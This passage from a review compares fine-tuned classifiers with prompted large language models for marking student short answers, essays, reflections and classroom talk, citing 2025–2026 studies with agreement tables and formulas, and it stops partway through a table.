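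Asher and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 400 adults and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model released in 2026. The participants practised writing equations for fencing problems. In one, a rectangular yard with sides x and y has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, a second also saw a standard explanation, and a third saw the answer, the explanation and a personalised account of any mistake. A fourth group discussed the problem with a Socratic tutor, which asked questions until the participant found the answer or had received six replies.

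One participant in the Socratic group began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then whether the gate took up all or only part of the side, and the participant worked out the correct equation. Participants resolved 131 of their 206 errors in this way. On harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had read either kind of explanation, a gain of 0.24 standard deviations. No one reviewed the tutor's messages, but its prompt included the correct equation.

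The gain was only just statistically significant and did not extend to other kinds of fencing problem. The Socratic sessions averaged 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven for the others, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. Still, participants found the Socratic sessions less frustrating than reading explanations, which the researchers had not expected.

The personalised explanations did not lead to significantly better scores than the standard one, and explanations in general did not reliably beat the correct answer alone, although participants rated them as more helpful. This somewhat favours systems that select prepared messages, because the main reason to generate feedback is to address each student's exact mistake. The comparison isn't exact, because everyone received the same standard explanation, whereas a classifier could choose one to suit the type of mistake.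 The personalised text was also added to the standard explanation, which may have given beginners too much to read.

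## Which system marks short answers more accurately?

Both kinds of system need to mark accurately, because a wrong diagnosis spoils even well-worded feedback. Partly correct answers need the most care, because the feedback has to confirm one part and question another. Suppose a student explains that smoking leaves less oxygen in the blood but never connects oxygen with energy. If the software credits the missing step, the feedback will address something else, and the student won't learn about the gap.

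In most direct comparisons, fine-tuned classifiers have agreed with experts more closely than prompted models, mainly because the prompted models misjudged partly correct answers. Prompted models released in 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap, and on some exams they agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another.

### Two biology questions and ten criteria

In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of system with a human expert. High-school students in Israel answered two questions in Hebrew about cellular respiration, the process by which cells use oxygen to release energy from food. In the first, they had to explain how the carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke, which binds to haemoglobin more strongly than oxygen does, makes exercise harder. In the second, they had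 to explain why a man with anaemia, who has too few red blood cells, struggles to exercise.

Both questions shared a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria, one of which was whether the answer mentioned a change in the rate or amount of energy production. An expert in biology education marked the answers of 669 students, which the researchers used for training, and later those of another 152 students, which they used as the test. Five other markers then scored the test answers:

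- a second expert, after a short discussion of the rubric with the first
- DictaBERT, a Hebrew version of BERT, fine-tuned separately for each criterion and question
- GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, each with a separate prompt for every criterion that included five answers that met it and five that did not

The researchers ran each prompt three times and took the majority verdict. They then counted the criteria on which a marker disagreed with the first expert. If the expert's verdicts are e₁ to e₁₀ and the marker's are m₁ to m₁₀, with 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", then

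distance = |e₁ − m₁| + |e₂ − m₂| + … + |e₁₀ − m₁₀|

An invented answer shows why this is more useful than comparing totals:

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both give the answer 5 out of 10, but they disagree on criteria 5 and 7, so the distance is 2. Feedback based on the software's verdicts would tell the student to add something already in the answer and would not mention something that is missing.

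These were the average distances:

| Marker | Smoking question | Anaemia question |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned DictaBERT | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 3.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.66 | 1.42 |

DictaBERT's yes-or-no verdicts differed from the expert's 8% to 9% of the time, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.2 and 2% to 3% for the second expert. These averages give equal weight to each total score from 0 to 10, however many students earned it, so a typical class would see slightly different error rates.

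Claude nearly matched the encoder on the smoking question but did far worse than any other marker on the anaemia question. It credited anaemia answers that met none of the criteria with an average of 5.57 criteria. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues call its behaviour erratic but do not explain it. Something in the anaemia prompts may have caused a problem specific to Claude, since the GPT models did much better with the same prompts. A teacher who tested Claude only on the smoking question would not have found this problem.

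### Why partly correct answers cause most of the errors

The averages hide a large difference between complete and incomplete answers. In this table, each cell gives the distance for the smoking question and then for the anaemia question:

| Expert's total | Second expert | DictaBERT | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.09, 0.17 | 1.10, 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.12, 0.33 | 1.12, 1.50 | 2.70, 2.33 |
| 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.27, 1.18 | 0.09, 0 |

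On answers that met four to seven criteria, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the expert on an average of 2.25 to 2.96 criteria, and DictaBERT on 0.86 to 1.50. The second expert disagreed with the first on an average of no more than 0.50, so the answers were clear enough for people who knew the rubric to mark consistently.

The GPT models marked fully correct answers more accurately than the encoder, DictaBERT. In anaemia answers that met all ten criteria, DictaBERT missed more than one criterion on average, while GPT-5.2 missed none. A system based on DictaBERT would probably have given a student with a perfect answer a needless correction.

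GPT-5.2 may have done well on perfect answers partly because it gives credit too easily, which rarely causes errors when everything deserves credit. The results for the weakest answers fit this explanation. When the expert gave a total of 0, every disagreement was undeserved credit, and GPT-5.2 gave several times as much of it as DictaBERT did. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not report whether the errors on answers in the middle were too generous or too harsh.

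They suggest that very good and very bad answers give clear signals, while those in between require a judgement about what the rubric's author would accept. For example, if a student writes that the muscles "get weak", the marker must decide whether that counts as mentioning energy production. An encoder can learn such decisions from hundreds of marked answers, whereas a prompted model has only the instructions and a few examples. GPT-4o did worst on middling answers when it had only two examples.

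The study is limited to two very similar questions, and with 152 students spread over eleven possible totals, each average in the second table is based on about 14 answers. Its prompts came from earlier work with GPT-4o, which may be why the newer GPT-5.2 did no better. DictaBERT learned from the same expert whose marking served as the standard, so the test measured agreement with one expert rather than accuracy in an absolute sense. Learning from one marker is still a real advantage for a teacher who wants software to apply their own standards.

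Earlier comparisons gave similar results in other subjects and languages. Kortemeyer found in *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4* (2023) that GPT-4 did worse than specially trained language models on SciEntsBank and Beetle, two standard collections of marked science answers. Ferreira Mello and colleagues compared fine-tuned BERT models with few-shot GPT-4o in *Automatic Short Answer Grading in the LLM Era* (2025). Gurin Schleifer and colleagues report that BERT did better in that study on both undergraduate computer science answers in English and eighth-grade biology answers in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, so these results mainly show that the encoder's advantage was not limited to Hebrew or biology.

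### What makes an answer hard to mark

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, studied difficult answers by borrowing a method that exam boards use for difficult questions. They prompted 17 open-weight models, whose developers had released them for anyone to run, to label the answers in SciEntsBank and Beetle. They then gave each model an ability score and each student answer a difficulty score. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

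probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of labelling an answer correctly when its ability equals the answer's difficulty, and about a 27% chance when its ability is one point lower. The researchers also let each model's ability vary by question.

On the hardest fifth of the SciEntsBank answers, Google's Gemma 3 12B marked 16.6% correctly and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B marked 2.1% correctly. Low scores are partly expected here because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so the hardest answers are largely the ones that most of the models got wrong.

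The experts had labelled each answer correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject. As answers became harder, the models increasingly chose "partially correct" for answers that belonged under one of the other four labels. But when a hard answer really was partially correct, they often labelled it "correct". In feedback, the first mistake could lead a student who had contradicted the science to think the answer was partly right, and the second could end the conversation before the student had fixed anything.

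All 17 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models may make fewer of these mistakes. Answers that were hard to mark tended to have little in common with the reference answer or with other students' answers, so a student with an unusual but valid explanation may be more likely to get a wrong mark.

### New answers and new questions

A school can use a marking system on questions it was trained on or on new ones. To test both cases, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) released *ALICE*, a collection of 16,572 answers to 112 biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics questions from German schools. For testing, they held back some of the answers to 90 questions and all of the answers to the other 22.

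Most answers in the collection have three kinds of score. In one task, students had to use their measurements to write two "the more … the more" statements about positioning a solar cell. The first score depends on whether they gave no statement, one, or both. The second covers knowledge, such as whether they used the idea that light becomes electrical energy. The third covers skills, such as reasoning from the experiment's results. A student can earn full marks on the first without mentioning energy conversion.

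Sun and colleagues fine-tuned six models in two ways. One was ordinary classification with a fixed set of levels. In the other, which they call rubric retrieval, the model reads the answer together with the rubric's description of one level and gives the pair a score for how well they match. It repeats this for every level, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of level j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all levels

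If the scores for "no statement", "one statement" and "both statements" are 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, the probabilities are about 14%, 63% and 23%, so the model marks the answer as "one statement". Because the model takes the level descriptions as input, it can mark answers to a new question that has a different number of levels.

The researchers also tested five prompted models without examples. These are the best macro-F1 scores for each method:

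| Test | Method | Answer overall | Knowledge | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, familiar questions | Fixed levels | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.717 |
| New answers, familiar questions | Rubric retrieval | 0.767 | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| New questions | Fixed levels | 0.664 | 0.534 | 0.606 |
| New questions | Rubric retrieval | 0.695 | 0.600 | 0.654 |
| New questions | Prompted model | 0.661 | 0.599 | 0.603 |

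Both fine-tuned methods did worse on new questions, but the performance of rubric retrieval fell less. Among the prompted models, GPT-5-mini was best at scoring the answer overall and knowledge, and GPT-4o-mini was best at scoring skills. On knowledge, GPT-5-mini was only 0.001 behind the best fine-tuned model. GPT-5-mini depended heavily on the rubric, and its score for the answer overall fell to 0.433 when the prompt gave only the names of the levels.

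Sun and colleagues did not test prompted models on familiar questions, where fine-tuned models scored highest. Familiar questions are the more relevant test for a school that sets the same questions every year.

The best fine-tuned models on new questions were mostly small versions of Llama 3.2, a generative model that the researchers trained to work as a classifier by outputting a score instead of text. The two BERT-type encoders did worse and did not always beat the prompted models. Their best scores on new questions were below GPT-5-mini's for the answer overall (0.622) and for knowledge (0.537), but slightly above the prompted models' for skills (0.606).

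The ranking also depends on the measure. On quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones, GPT-5-mini beat every fine-tuned model at marking knowledge on new questions, with 0.704 against a best of 0.648, so its wrong marks were probably closer to the right level than theirs. On skills it fell far behind, with 0.334 against 0.560. A nearly correct mark may be less useful for feedback than for scoring, because if each level has its own message, a mark one level off still produces the wrong message.

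A public competition used an earlier release of the same collection. *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring* (Gombert, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that entrants tried fine-tuning, prompting and combinations of the two. Large language models adapted to the task won every category. The overall winner fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models, rewrote the rubrics as decision trees and checklists, and combined the models' outputs by vote. Scoring answers to new questions remained a central difficulty.

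A fine-tuned model's accuracy also depends on how it gives its mark. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama models either to score the rubric's levels or to write the mark as text. On new ALICE questions, the smallest Llama reached a macro-F1 of 0.665 by scoring the levels, but only 0.465 by writing the mark. The gap was smaller for a larger Llama, which reached 0.696 by scoring the levels and 0.625 by writing the mark. When the three levels were about equally common, every method found the middle one hardest, so fine-tuning reduces but does not remove the difficulty of marking partly correct answers.

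### Do prompted models mark too generously?

A marker can make many errors without being lenient overall. If it gives one student 3 points too many and another 3 too few, its average error is 3 points but its bias is zero. A lenient marker gives scores that are too high on average, so it accepts more wrong answers. In the Illinois computing experiment, accepting wrong answers harmed students' later performance.

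Several studies have found that prompted models mark too generously. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues cite Chang and Ginter (2024), who found that GPT-4 failed too few students and placed too few answers in the bottom half of the scale when marking short answers in Finnish from a range of university courses. Kortemeyer found that GPT-4 was also lenient in introductory physics. Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *S-GRADES*, a benchmark that combines 14 collections of marked essays and short answers, review a 2025 study by Seßler and colleagues. In that study, marks from GPT-4, Gemini and Claude correlated closely with human marks, but the models consistently overrated essays of middling quality. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (August 2026) reported similar findings for essays.

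But models are sometimes harsher than human markers. In Grévisse's 2024 study of medical courses, they were harsher in some courses and more generous in others. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation among prompted models on two coding exams at one university, where two people graded every submission. On the machine learning exam, 15 of 17 open-weight models gave marks that were too high. On the computer vision exam, some of the same models marked too high and others too low, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked too low by an average of 4.45 marks out of 35.

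Telling a model to be strict can make its marking worse. Habibullah and colleagues tested a short instruction that included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the computer vision exam, it made the marks from 14 of the 17 open-weight models unusable, and three models gave almost every student zero. Sometimes a model listed partial credit in its explanation and then entered a mark of 0. The wording of the policy caused the problem, not the harsh tone. When the researchers kept the policy but described the grader as "fair", one of the three models still failed to grade.

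Models available only through their developers' services were steadier. GPT-5.5's average error on the computer vision exam rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On the machine learning exam, the strict instruction made seven of the open-weight models more accurate, because it partly offset their tendency to give too many marks. A teacher therefore cannot assume that an instruction that improves marking on one exam will also improve it on another.

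### Where prompted models match or beat the alternatives

With a neutral prompt, several models gave marks on these exams that were closer to the average of the two human graders than the graders were to each other. On the computer vision exam, which 570 students took and which was marked out of 35, the human graders differed by an average of 2.61 marks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from their average by 1.64 and GPT-5.5 by 2.43. On the machine learning exam, which 1,038 students took and which was marked out of about 65, the human graders differed by 5.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from their average by 3.40, GPT-5.5 by 3.54 and Claude Opus 5 by 4.37.

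This comparison flatters the software, because averaging two graders cancels some of their individual errors. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also compared each model with the graders one at a time:

d = ½ × (|AI − grader 1| + |AI − grader 2|) − |grader 1 − grader 2|

If the graders give 20 and 26 and the model gives 23, d = ½ × (3 + 3) − 6 = −3. A negative average means that the model's marks differ less from the graders' marks than the graders' marks differ from each other. On the computer vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54, clearly better than a human grader by this standard. GPT-5.5 was about as good as a human grader, and Claude Opus 5 was worse, at +1.13.

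The researchers also fine-tuned five small open-weight models on marks from both exams. Before training, all five were worse than a human grader. After training, their average errors on students they had not seen were between 1.75 and 2.01 marks on the computer vision exam, and between 3.29 and 3.53 on the machine learning exam. These errors are roughly the same as those of the best prompted models, though the prompted models' figures cover all the students instead of a held-out group. The fine-tuned models also stayed accurate when the prompt told them to be harsh.

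Prompted models have also done well in school mathematics. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave exactly the same mark as human raters on 83.9% of answers, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.951. Kappa was 0.874 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.808 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human mark on only 53.9% of answers, so kappa can be fairly high even when there are many small disagreements. These results do not include a fine-tuned classifier, which might have done as well.

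In one direct comparison, a prompted model marked more accurately than a fine-tuned one. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reviews a 2026 study by Başaran in which several models marked a university exam in German as a foreign language. Among the AI systems, Claude Opus 4 came closest to the human markers, while a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 ranked low to middling. Gemma 3 is a fairly small generative model, so the result is only weak evidence about classifiers, but it shows that fine-tuning a model does not guarantee more accurate marking than prompting a stronger one.

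The exam results also come from a different task than the biology results. Habibullah and colleagues compared marks for whole exams, and their models graded long pieces of code against a reference solution and a detailed mark breakdown. A grader can reach the right total through errors that cancel out, as in the invented biology answer that both markers gave 5 out of 10. This does little harm when the student receives only a mark, but feedback on individual criteria would still be wrong.

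## Which system better recognises qualities defined by theory?

Fine-tuned models have usually matched experts' judgements of qualities such as "evaluates evidence" or "reflects on experience" better than prompted models have. Unlike the ideas expected in a biology answer, these qualities can't be fully listed in a rubric, and trained readers often disagree about whether a piece of writing shows them. The fine-tuned models' lead varies a lot, and is largest where the experts agree and have labelled many examples.

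### Critical thinking in school essays

Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, tested three models on 500 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. Their rubric divides critical thinking into six subskills:

- synthesising multiple sources
- evaluating the strength of evidence
- using counterarguments
- relying on facts more than opinions
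- drawing specific conclusions
- avoiding logical fallacies

Seven graduate students scored the essays on a scale of five levels: "Not Applicable", "Below Emerging", "Emerging", "Expanding" and "Exemplifying". An essay scored "Emerging" for evidence links its evidence to a conclusion but does not evaluate how strong or relevant that evidence is.

The researchers fine-tuned two models: ModernBERT, a recent encoder, and Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model that they trained to write only the level. They used 70% of the essays for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. They also prompted GPT-5 with the rubric, both alone and with example essays.

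| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.604 | 0.489 | 0.606 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.563 | 0.448 | 0.541 |
| Few-shot GPT-5 | 0.532 | 0.457 | 0.542 |
| Zero-shot GPT-5 | 0.543 | 0.443 | 0.487 |

Llama did best on every measure, while ModernBERT and few-shot GPT-5 were level on alpha. Peczuh and colleagues had required an alpha of at least 0.6 from their human coders, and Llama was the only model to reach it. But it did so on only one of the six subskills:

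| Subskill | Alpha among human coders | Alpha between Llama and the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesising sources | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Evaluating evidence | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Using counterarguments | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Facts and opinions | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Avoiding fallacies | 0.79 | 0.41 |

Llama's six figures average 0.44, well below its overall 0.606. The overall figure is probably higher because it pools subskills with different typical levels. Most essays were at the lowest level for synthesising sources and in the middle for drawing conclusions, so a model can raise its pooled figure just by predicting the typical level for each subskill. The same effect probably raises the overall figures for ModernBERT and GPT-5.

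The subskill "evaluating evidence" had the lowest alpha but nearly the highest accuracy, at 76.8%. The human coders had placed 73% of the essays at "Emerging", and Llama chose that level almost every time. Only 16 of the 500 essays were at a higher level, too few for a model to learn what they had in common. Feedback based on these labels would tell nearly every student to start evaluating their evidence, even those who already had. The breakdown by subskill covers only Llama, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 would have recognised the higher-level essays.

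Most of Llama's mistakes on logical fallacies were off by one level. One student's essay about the Electoral College gave accurate facts about the number of electors but also complained that it was unfair for Texas to have so many more than New York. Llama gave this complaint too much weight and scored the essay "Emerging" instead of "Expanding". The human coders had definitions of particular fallacies, such as false equivalence, which the models did not receive. Providing these definitions might help both kinds of system.

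### How human disagreement limits the scores

A model's score depends on the quality of the human labels as well as on the model. Suppose that half of a set of essays really do evaluate evidence, and that two experts each misjudge one essay in ten at random. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the essays, so their kappa is

(0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

A system that was always right would agree with each expert on 90% of the essays, giving a kappa of 0.80. A better understanding of the construct could not raise this score, because that expert is wrong about the other 10%.

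This perfect system agrees with each expert more than the experts agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not an exact ceiling. A fine-tuned model could score even higher than 0.80 if an expert's mistakes followed a pattern. For example, if a coder always accepts an anecdote as strong evidence, the model can learn to do the same, and its score will rise even though it has learned the construct less well. A prompted model is unlikely to learn that habit from a rubric. Some of the lead of fine-tuned models in these comparisons may come from imitating the coders' mistakes.

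The figures for human agreement are also uncertain. In the critical-thinking study, they come from a round in which four coders scored only ten essays. Agreement on facts and opinions was low mainly because the coders couldn't see the texts students had been given, so they couldn't always tell which statements were facts. Three coders who joined later agreed much better with the first group on this subskill, with an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.82. Llama's 0.56 therefore looks equal to the agreement within the first group but well below the agreement between the two groups.

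### Talk in mathematics lessons

Human disagreement explains much less about the errors in TalkMoves, a collection of 567 transcripts of school mathematics lessons. Its labels come from accountable talk theory, which holds that teachers should organise discussions so that all students can take part. *Towards Actionable Pedagogical Feedback* (Naim, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory's three dimensions as the learning community, content knowledge and rigorous thinking. A talk move is something a teacher or student says that serves one of these dimensions, such as asking a student to respond to a classmate's idea.

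*Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) describes an application, built using an earlier set of 501 transcripts, that tells teachers how often they make each of six moves. Two trained annotators had labelled the sentences, and their agreement (kappa) was above 0.90 for every move each time it was checked.

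In the original TalkMoves paper, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, reached a macro-F1 of 0.76. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025) tested six prompted models, giving them the definitions from the annotators' manual and varying the number of examples. The best result, a kappa of 0.58, came from Claude Opus 4.5 with all the examples in the manual.

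The scores of 0.76 and 0.58 can't be compared directly, because macro-F1 and kappa can differ widely for the same verdicts. In the earlier invented example of 100 student answers, they were 0.69 and 0.38. Common labels also affect kappa more than macro-F1, and in TalkMoves the most common label by far is "none", for sentences that contain no talk move.

Vanacore and Kizilcec also report an F1 of 0.61 for Claude, so the comparison on a common measure is 0.76 to 0.61, as Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *EduBehaviors*. Suresh and colleagues excluded "none" when they calculated F1, and their RoBERTa models scored about 0.79. Claude averaged 0.56 over the same six moves.

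A comparison that corrects for chance is also possible. Suresh and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is closely related to kappa. If a system labels c of N sentences correctly, then

kappa = (cN − S) / (N² − S)

S is the number of times the system used each label multiplied by the number of times the experts used it, summed over all labels. MCC has the same numerator as kappa but a different denominator. The two are equal when the system and the experts use each label equally often, and otherwise a positive MCC is higher than kappa. The RoBERTa models had an MCC of 0.77 to 0.78, so their kappa was probably a little lower but still well above Claude's 0.58.

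These comparisons are inexact because the models were tested on different samples of lessons. The classifier's test would have been easier if some of the sentences came from lessons it had seen in training. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Claude Opus 4.5. But the fine-tuned models lead by 0.15 or more on every measure, which is too much to dismiss as a difference between samples.

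Claude's errors were concentrated in certain moves. The examples below come from Suresh and colleagues, and the scores from Vanacore and Kizilcec:

| Move | Example | Claude's precision | Claude's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone together | "What did Eliza just say her equation was?" | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Getting students to relate to another's ideas | "Do you agree with Juan that the answer is 7/10?" | 0.64 | 0.75 |
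| Restating | "Add two here" | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Revoicing | "Julia told us she would add two here." | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Pressing for accuracy | "Can you give an example of an ordered pair?" | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Pressing for reasoning | "Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?" | 0.24 | 0.98 |

Claude found 98% of the sentences in which teachers pressed for reasoning, but about three in four of the sentences it gave this label were mislabelled. An application that relied on it would report that teachers pressed for reasoning about four times as often as the experts judged. A teacher who rarely asked for reasons might conclude that they had nothing to improve.

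Vanacore and Kizilcec suggest that models do better on explicit moves, such as repeating a student's words, than on moves that require them to infer the teacher's purpose. Claude's high recall and low precision for pressing for reasoning also suggest that it applied this label more broadly than the annotators did. Including all the manual's examples helped with some moves more than others. Claude's kappa for keeping everyone together rose from 0.13 to 0.47, but its precision for pressing for reasoning rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labelled sentences gives a model far more evidence of which sentences the annotators counted as each move.

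A generative model can also learn to recognise qualities defined by theory through fine-tuning. *Measuring Five Accountable Talk Moves to Improve Instruction at Scale* (2023) compared fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and RoBERTa. GPT-3's F1 was 3 to 12 points higher on four moves but more than 20 points lower on the fifth, so neither model had a consistent advantage.

### Reflection by software students

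Researchers were using encoders to classify reflective writing before they had strong prompted models to compare them with. Wulff and colleagues (2023), for example, used BERT on the written reflections of trainee physics teachers. Minish, Galster and Gilson (2026), in *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering*, compared the two kinds of system directly. Each week, 91 students in New Zealand wrote about what they had done well and less well, and what they would change. Three annotators labelled 1,518 of their responses for eight indicators, and a response could show any number of them.

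The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on these labels and gave the annotators' guidelines to two prompted models, Qwen3 14B and gpt-oss 20B, without labelled responses. RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.809, compared with 0.745 for Qwen3 and 0.734 for gpt-oss. These are the results for RoBERTa and the better prompted model:

| Indicator | Alpha among annotators | RoBERTa F1 | Qwen3 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.87 | 0.805 | 0.819 |
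| Understanding | 0.84 | 0.930 | 0.790 |
| Feelings | 0.82 | 0.800 | 0.722 |
| Reasoning | 0.72 | 0.732 | 0.673 |
| Perspective | 0.68 | 0.595 | 0.508 |
| New learning | 0.79 | 0.844 | 0.788 |
| Hindsight | 0.85 | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| Future intention | 0.89 | 0.903 | 0.860 |

Both models did well on future intention, which students often signal with phrases such as "next week I will". Both did worst on perspective, which was also hardest for the annotators. The annotators' alpha for perspective was only 0.33 in their first round, and rose to 0.68 after they clarified that the viewpoint had to belong to someone other than the writer.

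The gap was largest for "understanding", a label on which the annotators agreed well. Minish and colleagues define understanding as a personal interpretation of an experience, and reasoning as an analysis of concrete causes. "I think communication is important for teamwork" shows understanding. A student shows reasoning by blaming a clash between two versions of the code on the team's failure to say who was editing which files. When Qwen3 applied the label "understanding", it was right 95% of the time, but it missed about a third of the responses that should have had that label. This prompted model seems to have used a narrower definition than the annotators did, the opposite of Claude's mistake with "pressing for reasoning".

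RoBERTa's lead is probably smaller than the overall scores suggest. The researchers tried 1,000 combinations of training settings and chose the best using the same data that produced the final scores. Before this tuning, RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.777, still higher than Qwen3's. The prompted models were also fairly small, because the researchers ran them on their own computer to protect students' privacy. Neither model received labelled responses as examples. A larger model with examples might have closed the gap, but it would have needed a more powerful computer. RoBERTa classified a response in less than a tenth of a second, while the prompted models took 20 to 45 seconds on average.

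Minish and colleagues also treated RoBERTa as a fourth annotator and concluded that it reached human-level agreement on six of the eight indicators. The evidence for this is weak. For the perspective indicator, they report an alpha of 0.843 among RoBERTa and the human annotators on all 1,518 responses. But the counts of correct and incorrect labels from their main test imply a kappa of only about 0.39 between RoBERTa and the annotators. The higher figure most likely comes from a version of RoBERTa that had been trained on those responses.

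Scores from older studies of reflection can also be misleading. According to Minish and colleagues, Nehyba and Štefánik's annotators began with kappas of only 0.10 to 0.51. Nehyba and Štefánik then kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed, as Ullmann had done earlier. Removing the most ambiguous sentences raises the measured agreement and probably makes the classifier's task easier than it would be in a real course.

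### The parts and quality of an argument

*Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used essays from the same collection as the critical-thinking study, but with different labels. Its models had to divide each essay into segments, classify each segment as one of seven types, such as claim, rebuttal or evidence, and rate it as ineffective, adequate or effective. The training set contained 3,353 essays.

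Of the models that a school could run itself, fine-tuned small generative models were best at the first two tasks. Given the correct segments, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B identified their types with a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a fine-tuned BERT. When the models had to find the segments themselves, the best small generative model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 0.51. It was better at recognising conclusions and evidence than counterclaims and rebuttals, which a reader can identify only by working out what they oppose.

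The small models ranked differently on quality. With the correct segments, Gemma did best with a few-shot prompt, scoring 0.45, compared with 0.25 for BERT. Fine-tuning generally made the small generative models worse. Favero and colleagues suspect that the quality labels were inconsistent. That would explain why the same essays were much more useful for training models to identify the parts of an argument than to judge whether it was effective. But inconsistent labels cannot be the whole explanation, because a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored highest of all on quality.

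### Where prompting does as well or better

The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by about 0.15 macro-F1 in TalkMoves, 0.06 in the reflection study and 0.03 in the critical-thinking study. The number of labelled examples fell in the same order, from more than 100,000 sentences to 1,518 responses and then 500 essays. However, human agreement was also highest in TalkMoves, and the prompted models differed between studies, so the effect of more labels cannot be separated from the effects of more consistent labels or different prompted models.

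To test what happens when a construct has no labels, Peczuh and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on two of the three groups of subskills and tested it on the third. Its alpha fell to 0.42, below the 0.49 that GPT-5 achieved without any examples. Without the rubric, Llama's alpha was close to zero. A school that adds a new construct to its rubric would therefore do better to start with a prompted model, although neither result reached the standard the researchers had set for people.

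Prompting can also be enough when a construct is easy to recognise from the wording. *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI* (He and Xu, 2025) used GPT-4 to sort tutors' replies about Italian vocabulary into questions, hints, corrections and confirmations. GPT-4 reached a kappa of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.81, while an earlier trained model had scored 0.72. That model used an older technique than BERT, so a modern classifier might have done better. Crowd workers playing tutors wrote the replies and labelled each one as they wrote it. This probably made the categories clearer than in a real lesson, where a teacher's question can also be a hint.

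## When does fine-tuning lose its advantage?

Fine-tuning tends to lose its advantage when a label's name is enough to define it, or when experts have labelled too few examples. Most comparisons can't show why a fine-tuned model performed better, because they test a small encoder trained on the task against a large generative model given only a prompt. The two models differ in training, size, and whether they choose a label or write one.

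### Training, size or a fixed list

To isolate the effect of training, *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without it. The test used answers from 2,861 biology students at US universities to three questions, which asked how a mutation that puts a "stop" signal in the middle of a gene would affect replication (copying the DNA), transcription (copying the DNA into RNA) and translation (building a protein from the RNA). Only translation changes. Experts had marked each answer correct, incomplete or incorrect.

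The researchers trained the models on answers from 1,430 students and tested them on about 1,000 others:

| Model | Replication | Transcription | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 68.2% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 75.0% | 73.1% | 77.8% |
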